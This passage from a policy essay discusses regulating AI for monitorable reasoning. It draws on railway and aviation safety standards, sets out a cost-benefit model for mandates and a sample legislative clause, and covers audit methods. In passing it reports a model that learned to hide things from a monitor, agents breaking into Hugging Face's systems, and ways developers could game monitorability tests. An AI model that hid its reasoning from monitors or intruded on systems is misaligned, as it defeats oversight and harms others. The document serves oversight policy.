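- *highly recommended*: a developer who doesn't use it has to explain the alternative in writing;
- *recommended*: the developer should consider it, usually as part of a combination;
- *not recommended*: a developer who does use it has to justify the choice.

For example, the standard recommends formal methods at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. It also lists combinations of techniques that an assessor will accept without further argument. A developer can use a newer technique, but has to convince an independent assessor that it works equally well. EU rules for train control refer to the standard, so suppliers of signalling equipment can't ignore it.

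This lets a standard favour a design practice without making it a fixed legal requirement, and a later investigator can check the written reasons. The grades also reflect their committee's judgement, which can become outdated. The 2011 edition did not recommend artificial intelligence for correcting faults at any level from 1 to 4. This kept unpredictable software out of signalling, but a supplier with good evidence for a new method would have had to argue against the standard.

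### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its safety-critical software controls, among other things, when a train must brake and when its doors may open. Matra Transport developed this software with the *B method*, in which engineers write a precise mathematical specification and refine it in stages until a tool can translate it into ordinary program code. At each stage, the method generates statements that must be true for the more detailed version to agree with the previous one, and engineers have to prove all of them.

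Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, gives these figures in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (2007):

| Part of the work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lines of specification and refinement in B | 115,000 |
| Lines of program code in Ada | 86,000 |
| Statements to prove | 27,800 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% |
| Time people spent on those proofs | 7.1 person-months |

Software proved the other 91.9% automatically. People had to help with about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 months, or about 15 proofs a day at 21 working days a month. That doesn't include the time spent writing the 115,000 lines of B, which required engineers with unusual training. The proofs let the company skip unit tests. Abrial reports that nobody found an error in the proved software during later testing or in its first years of operation.

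The proofs showed that the code matched the specification. People still had to check that the specification described a safe railway, and a separate technique protected against faults in the processor. The method covered only the safety-critical part of the system, which Matra's engineers had kept separate from functions such as passenger information. This separation made the proofs manageable, and the verified safeguard on the warehouse robot relies on the same kind of separation.

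An incident in Wales shows what can happen when such a boundary is in the wrong place. In October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line ran without their temporary speed limits after a signalling computer restarted overnight. The signallers' screen still showed the limits as active. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 kilometres an hour where the limit was 30. Nobody was hurt, and a driver reported the fault. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that none of the system's design, approval and testing processes had revealed that a single failure could remove the limits. The trains ran according to the data they received, so verifying their onboard software would not have prevented the incident.

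### What does not carry over to AI

All three industries had problems just outside what their rules covered. Voting officials kept paper records that voters didn't read, Boeing verified its code against bad requirements, and the Welsh signalling system lost data before it reached the trains. A rule for AI could fail similarly if it protected a model's written reasoning but didn't cover who reads that reasoning or what the model can do without writing it down.

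These industries also had three advantages that AI regulators lack. The first is stable technology. RTCA published DO-178B in 1992 and its successor in 2011, and engineers still write most aircraft software in the form both versions assume. A list of recommended AI architectures from 2022 would have been no help with looped models, and the two sides in the Astra dispute still disagree about how much looping affects monitorability.

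These fields also have the advantage of agreed specifications. An election has a correct count, and two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. People argue about the details, but they can write down most of what the software has to do. Developers of a general assistant can specify parts of the system, such as which files an agent may open, but not helpfulness or harm in general. Métro line 14 is therefore good evidence for requiring proofs about a narrow safeguard, but not for requiring them about a whole language model.

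The largest practical difference from AI is the slower release cycle. American officials keep voting equipment for nearly ten years on average, so a certificate that takes two years can still be worth having. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. The first voting system certified under version 2.0 applied in February 2023 and passed in July 2025. An OpenAI model that took as long to certify would be several generations old by the time it passed.

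Regulators could slow AI releases down, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would slightly. They could also attach the requirement to parts that change less often than the model. A gateway that logs tool calls can stay the same when the developer replaces the model behind it, just as a county can keep its paper ballots when it buys a new scanner. Software independence carries over best because it relies on evidence that survives a software fault, so no particular version of the software has to be correct. Its limit is that an agent may do damage before anyone reads the log, whereas election officials can recount ballots before anyone takes office.

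## Deciding on a requirement, writing it and checking compliance

A rule about the gateways that log an agent's tool calls could outlast many generations of AI models. But it would cost money, so a legislature first has to decide whether the benefit is worth the expense.

### A rule for choosing

The decision depends on four amounts, all in millions of dollars a year:

- *c* is what the design practice costs the developer, including lost performance;
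- *b* is the developer's own gain from it, for example from fewer faults;
- *B* is the gain to everyone, including the developer;
- *k* is the cost of enforcement.

There are three cases:

1. If b is greater than c, the practice pays for itself, and a published standard may be enough.
2. If b is less than c but B is greater than c + k, there is a case for paying developers to adopt the practice or for requiring it.
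3. Otherwise, there is no case for either.

Even a practice that is worth the effort for developers may need a standard, because they can overlook it. Most of the freelancers who had stored passwords insecurely could fix the problem in a few hours, but they did so only after somebody asked them to.

These invented figures illustrate the second case: c = 15, b = 5, B = 30 and k = 2. If the developer adopts the practice, the net gain to society is

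B − c − k = 30 − 15 − 2 = 13

The developer itself loses c − b = 10, so it won't adopt the practice voluntarily. A government that pays for adoption has to offer more than $10 million a year. A government that requires it has to make non-compliance cost more than that on average. If the regulator has a 25% chance of detecting a breach, then

penalty > (c − b) ÷ 0.25 = 40

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small here, even if the state caught the company every year. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would be large enough for any company with revenue above about $1.3 billion.

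The regulator could also spend more on inspections. If doubling k to 4 raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough, but the net gain would fall to 11. Raising the penalty would in theory cost less, but courts may hesitate to impose a very large one, and a larger penalty gives a company more reason to hide a breach. A design that makes breaches easier to detect avoids this tradeoff.

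Paying companies to use readable designs produces the same net gain in this calculation as requiring them to, but taxpayers bear the cost. Payments also need inspections, since a company could take the money and build something else. They suit small developers and practices that are still experimental, but would be hard to justify for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which could threaten to abandon readable designs unless the government paid them more.

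B is usually the hardest amount to estimate. In the example it is 30, and it has to exceed 17 to justify a rule. People other than the developer receive 25 of the 30. If the practice protects them against an accident that would cause $5 billion of harm, it has to reduce the annual chance of that accident by half a percentage point to be worth 25 to them. If it reduces the chance by only a fifth of a point, they gain 10 and B is 15, which is too low to justify a rule. Nobody has measured how much readable reasoning reduces the chance of an accident, so a legislator has to judge whether the plausible values of B lie mostly above or below 17.

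### When developers would comply if their rivals did

A developer's cost may depend on what its competitors do. Suppose that only 4 of the 15 pays for extra computing, and the other 11 is profit lost when customers leave for a rival with a cheaper design. If every rival keeps the checkable design, those customers stay and the cost falls to 4, which is less than the developer's own gain of 5.

The table gives one developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars a year, compared with a market where nobody uses the design. Here *g* is the profit the developer would make from its rivals' customers if it alone dropped the design.

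| | Rivals keep the design | Rivals drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | +1 | −10 |
| Developer drops it | +g | 0 |

If g is less than 1, the developer will keep the design as long as it believes that its rivals will. The companies then need only an agreement and a reliable way to check compliance. If g is 6, the developer does better by dropping the design whatever its rivals do, and an agreement without penalties will probably collapse. The developer gains 5 by breaking the agreement, so if the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must exceed 20, which is half of what the regulator needed when the developer had to comply alone.

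The calculation for society changes too, because when a customer moves from one company to another, the first company's loss is largely the second one's gain. If 11 of the 15 is lost business of this kind, the design costs society only 4, and the net gain is 30 − 4 − 2 = 24. A legislator who hears that a rule would cost a company $15 million should therefore ask how much of that would go to competitors, and whether those competitors are in the same country.

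Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo take a similar approach in their IAPS report on preserving readable reasoning. They match the policy to the size of the monitorability tax. They define this tax more broadly than OpenAI does, as the developer's overall cost compared with the benefit to society.

A voluntary agreement can work when g in the table is small, but the agreement needs the force of law when g is large. If customers would leave for companies in countries without such a law, governments may need an agreement among themselves.

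Nobody knows how large the tax will be for future architectures, so IAPS recommends three steps that make sense whatever its size. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance before adopting a policy that depends on them. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. The government preparations are the easiest of these to put off, because they produce nothing visible until a rule exists. But a legislature that waits may pass a rule whose violations are very unlikely to be detected.

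### Arguments for a mandate

Most of the benefit in the example goes to people who have no say in the developer's design. Hugging Face did not choose how OpenAI built the agents that broke into its systems, and O'Keefe and Winter cite such incidents in arguing for keeping AI open to scrutiny. Under American law, outsiders get little warning of these incidents. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, developers have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days, but only if they judge it important to investors.

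One reply is that liability law can protect outsiders without prescribing a design. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, b would rise nearly to B, and developers would adopt every worthwhile practice out of self-interest. This argument is good when applied to narrow systems such as warehouse robots, but weaker for opaque general-purpose models, because victims may be unable to prove what went wrong and the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

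Competition is a second reason for a mandate. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, argues that less readable reasoning gives OpenAI a commercial advantage and has started a race. Davies and Bearman report signs of the same decline at other companies. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Greater capability could have caused all three declines, so they don't prove there is a race.

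*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict outside limits on themselves on 30 November. A reprint of the column, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards work before passing each new capability threshold.

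The argument from competition is strongest for expensive, lasting design choices and weak for cheap ones such as keeping logs. A sceptic can answer that these companies are already free to be more careful. Anthropic, for instance, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in a post that Common Dreams quotes. But a company can make up for a six-week delay more easily than for years without a cheaper architecture that its rivals use.

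Deadlines are another reason for a mandate, since developers in a hurry tend to skip tests, reviews and documentation. But a legal duty doesn't give them more time, and a hurried team can comply badly. Design rules have an advantage over testing rules here, because engineers settle a model's architecture and logging system long before launch, and both are still in place when the team is short of time.

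### Arguments against a mandate

Measures of monitorability may not be ready, since Korbak and colleagues leave open how best to measure it and how much is enough. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, says that most policy interventions in this area involve complex tradeoffs. The only two ideas in which he sees no significant drawbacks are developing the measures and using them in decisions about training and deployment.

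A recent change to Davies and Bearman's proposal supports this caution. The first version, from July 2026, measured readability by the share of a model's reasoning that counted as human language. By November they had replaced this with a score for how easily a person can follow the text. If a legislature had copied the July version into a statute, the statute would now use a measure they had abandoned.

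A fixed limit can become outdated just as quickly. When The Decoder reported in March on how well models could control their reasoning, a legal maximum of 10% would have seemed reasonable. Six months later, that limit might have blocked Astra's release because of an ability that is only an indirect sign of danger.

A legislature can reduce this problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency choose and update the tests. It can also require companies to report results before it sets a pass mark. Both approaches give the agency a lot of discretion, and companies will lobby it for easier tests.

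A rule could also freeze the technology. For example, a ban on training a model's reasoning text would rule out a method that may repair damaged reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

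information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

Suppose a model answers yes to half of all questions and no to the other half. Before reading the model's reasoning, a reader has one *bit* of uncertainty about each answer, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information.

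The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. A high score is not enough by itself, because reasoning that only stated the answer would predict it perfectly without explaining it. But the results are a good argument against an absolute ban on training the reasoning text.

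Ending a restriction can also create risks. If a rule kept companies from using latent reasoning for five years and then ended, they could apply five years of extra computing power to it at once, and models might suddenly become much more capable and much harder to monitor. A regulator could try to avoid this by relaxing the limit in small steps, each conditional on test results.

Others worry that a law requiring readable reasoning would give false assurance. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning can mislead, and a hospital or ministry might assume that a model with clear explanations was safe. This is a reason to also require evidence that a monitor catches misconduct.

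David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to the burden on small companies. In the column that Ya Libnan reprinted, he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation by large companies to hold back smaller rivals. He says large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but companies with many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $2 million a year, for example, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million.

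A revenue threshold largely solves this problem, but it exempts small companies whose models are dangerous. AI safety advocates point out that people can download some smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. The legislature could place a requirement for readable reasoning on whoever trained the original model, because a business that customises the model seldom changes its architecture. The business would have duties of its own only if it retrained how the model reasons.

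Finally, developers might relocate. According to Common Dreams, Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A requirement for readable reasoning is much milder than a pause, but in the example it costs the developer $10 million a year, so a company would leave only if moving cost it less than that.

Applying the rule to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, gives companies less reason to leave, because they would have to give up their customers in that country to escape the rule. This works for a large market such as the United States or the EU, but a small country might lose access to the product. The rule also doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses only abroad. Covering those would require a verifiable agreement between governments.

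### A sample clause

The clause below shows how a legislature could require readable reasoning while allowing for these objections. The revenue threshold comes from California's law, and the definition of an advanced model comes from Redwood Research. The other numbers are invented.

> **Readable reasoning in advanced AI models.** (1) *Who is covered.* This section applies to any company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains general-purpose AI models. It covers every such model that is at least as capable as the best publicly available model of six months earlier, including models that only the company's own staff use. (2) *Duty.* The company must ensure that a monitor can detect serious misconduct by the model from its reasoning text, its actions and other evidence. (3) *Measure.* Before the company releases a model or lets it act on internal systems, the company must test the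 monitor on at least 1,000 runs with misconduct and 1,000 without, in scenarios that the Agency chooses. The results must show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 90% of misconduct. The monitor must flag no more than 2% of the honest runs. (4) *Default design.* The company must not train a model whose opaque serial depth is more than twice that of a reference model named by the Agency. It must not reward or penalise reasoning text for its content or style. (5) *Exceptions.* The company may depart from clause 4 if, before training begins, it gives the Agency written reasons and evidence that the model will be as easy to monitor as one that follows clause 4. It must still meet clauses 2 and 3. Each year the Agency must publish the number of exceptions and the main reasons for them. (6) *Records.* The company must keep the model's architecture, its reward code and a random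 sample of its training records for five years. (7) *Review.* The Agency must review the tests and the depth limit every six months. Clause 4 expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

The main duty concerns a property, monitorability, because there are many ways to lose it and a rule that banned particular methods would probably miss some of them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one way, which is rewarding a model for something other than what the developer wanted.

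The default design does prescribe methods, because a developer that discovers a problem with its architecture after training may have to start again. This part of the clause also makes the Frontier Model Forum's advice not to train reasoning to "look nice" binding by default. A developer can depart from the default if it explains why, as with the graded techniques in railway standards. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have proposed a similar test, which would require developers that move away from written reasoning to show that their models are no harder to monitor. Bakker and Anwar's proposed method could qualify for an exception.

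The number of test runs matters as much as the pass mark. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 cases of misconduct, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 1,000 cases, it has to catch about 916 to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%. A monitor with a true rate of 93% would fail that larger test by chance only about 4% of the time.

The Agency's choice of scenarios matters even more. If the reference model were as deep as GPT-4 and Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra would be within the depth limit, so whether it complied would depend largely on the scenarios. The Agency would therefore need staff who understand which kinds of misconduct matter most. It should publish its reasons for choosing the scenarios, but not the scenarios themselves.

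The expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken default. It applies only to the design rules, so if the legislature fails to renew them, developers still have to show that a monitor works.

### Checking compliance without exposing trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, and that the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. An inspector can still check each part of the clause while most of the details stay inside the company.

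| What to check | How to check it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Software calculates it on the company's own computers, and auditors interview engineers | The depth as a multiple of an open model's |
| No rewards for the content or style of reasoning | An auditor reads the reward code and a sample of training records at the company's offices | Whether the company complied |
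| The monitor's results | An auditor reruns a random sample of the tests | Detection and false alarm rates |
| The model in use is the one the company tested | An auditor compares digital fingerprints of the weights | Whether they match |
| No covered model is missing | An auditor compares the company's list of models with its records of computing use | The number of covered models |

Giving outsiders confidential access has some precedent. For an assessment in early 2026, developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning under agreed terms. The company and the auditor would have to settle in advance who may see the material, how they must store it and what they may publish.

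A company could choose a flattering way to calculate depth, because one method may give a lower figure than another for the same model. Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose their method and also apply it to open models. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation on an open model and check whether the method makes every model look shallow. A company could also send the Agency a fingerprint of its architecture file before training. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the architecture, but if there is a dispute later, the company can't substitute a different file without being caught.

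If the auditor relied on interviews instead of seeing the architecture, the law would need to protect employees who report false statements and to let the auditor choose whom to interview.

More automatic checks are in development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes *structured transparency*, in which the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check while the weights, training data and customer data stay private. One such claim is that a group of chips is running a particular model that has passed certain tests.

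Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that could help check this. A device on the network cable copies the data going in and out of the chips, and a verifier then repeats a random sample of the computations to see whether the results match. If 1% of the outputs came from a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

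Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, and pilots on a rack of chips don't show that it would work in a large data centre against a company trying to cheat. A research group at Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a tougher test, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Until such systems are ready, a regulator will depend mainly on auditors and employees.

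Qualified auditors are scarce. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, but The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that no profession yet exists to do them. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework, but they have not yet combined that skill with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI testing groups have that expertise, but they mostly test models rather than companies, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. Illinois has no licence for AI auditors and no board to discipline bad ones. A legislature that adopted the sample clause would need to create both, or employ the auditors itself.

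### How a requirement can fail

A company might tune its model's reasoning to pass the test. For *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers deliberately rewarded models for how their reasoning looked, and the paper's tests detected the damage. Those attempts were simple, though, and a developer that knew the test could be more subtle. The regulator should worry if a model did much better on the published scenarios than on secret ones, or if the company's records showed serious misconduct that the model's reasoning had not mentioned.

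Davies and Bearman argue that reporting several indicators together also makes this kind of gaming easier to notice. For example, a company could train its model to score well on a test of whether the reasoning matches the answer, but if the monitor still missed a lot of misconduct, the two results would look inconsistent.

Another danger is that nobody checks the paperwork. Companies would submit complete reports on time, auditors would sign them, and no model would ever fail. That could also happen if every developer complied, so the regulator needs a way to tell the difference. It could rerun the tests on a few randomly chosen models each year, or it could weaken a monitor with the company's permission, without telling the auditor, and see whether the auditor notices. An auditor who approves the weakened monitor probably isn't checking much. Nearly identical wording in reports on very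 different models is another bad sign.

Companies could also keep their least monitorable models internal. This is a growing concern because, according to the column reprinted in Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A rule that applied only at release would miss those models, even though they may be writing code for the next generation. The sample clause covers them, but a company could fail to report a model or classify it as a small experiment.

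Computing records can help reveal unreported models. Suppose a company's chips could have performed 10 units of work in a year, and its reported training, research and customer services account for 7. The remaining 3 may be idle time or maintenance, but the company should be able to show this. A sudden jump in ability between two reported models would also deserve questions, since the company may have trained an unreported one in between.

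Exceptions can gradually become the norm. If the Agency granted them for 2 of 20 models in the first year and 14 of 20 in the third, the default would have little effect. The increase could mean that the Agency has become too lenient or that the default is out of date. To find out which, the Agency could compare how well monitors work on models with and without exceptions. If they work equally well, it should change the default and spare developers the paperwork. If they miss more misconduct by the models with exceptions, the Agency has been accepting evidence that was too weak and should start refusing exceptions based on it.
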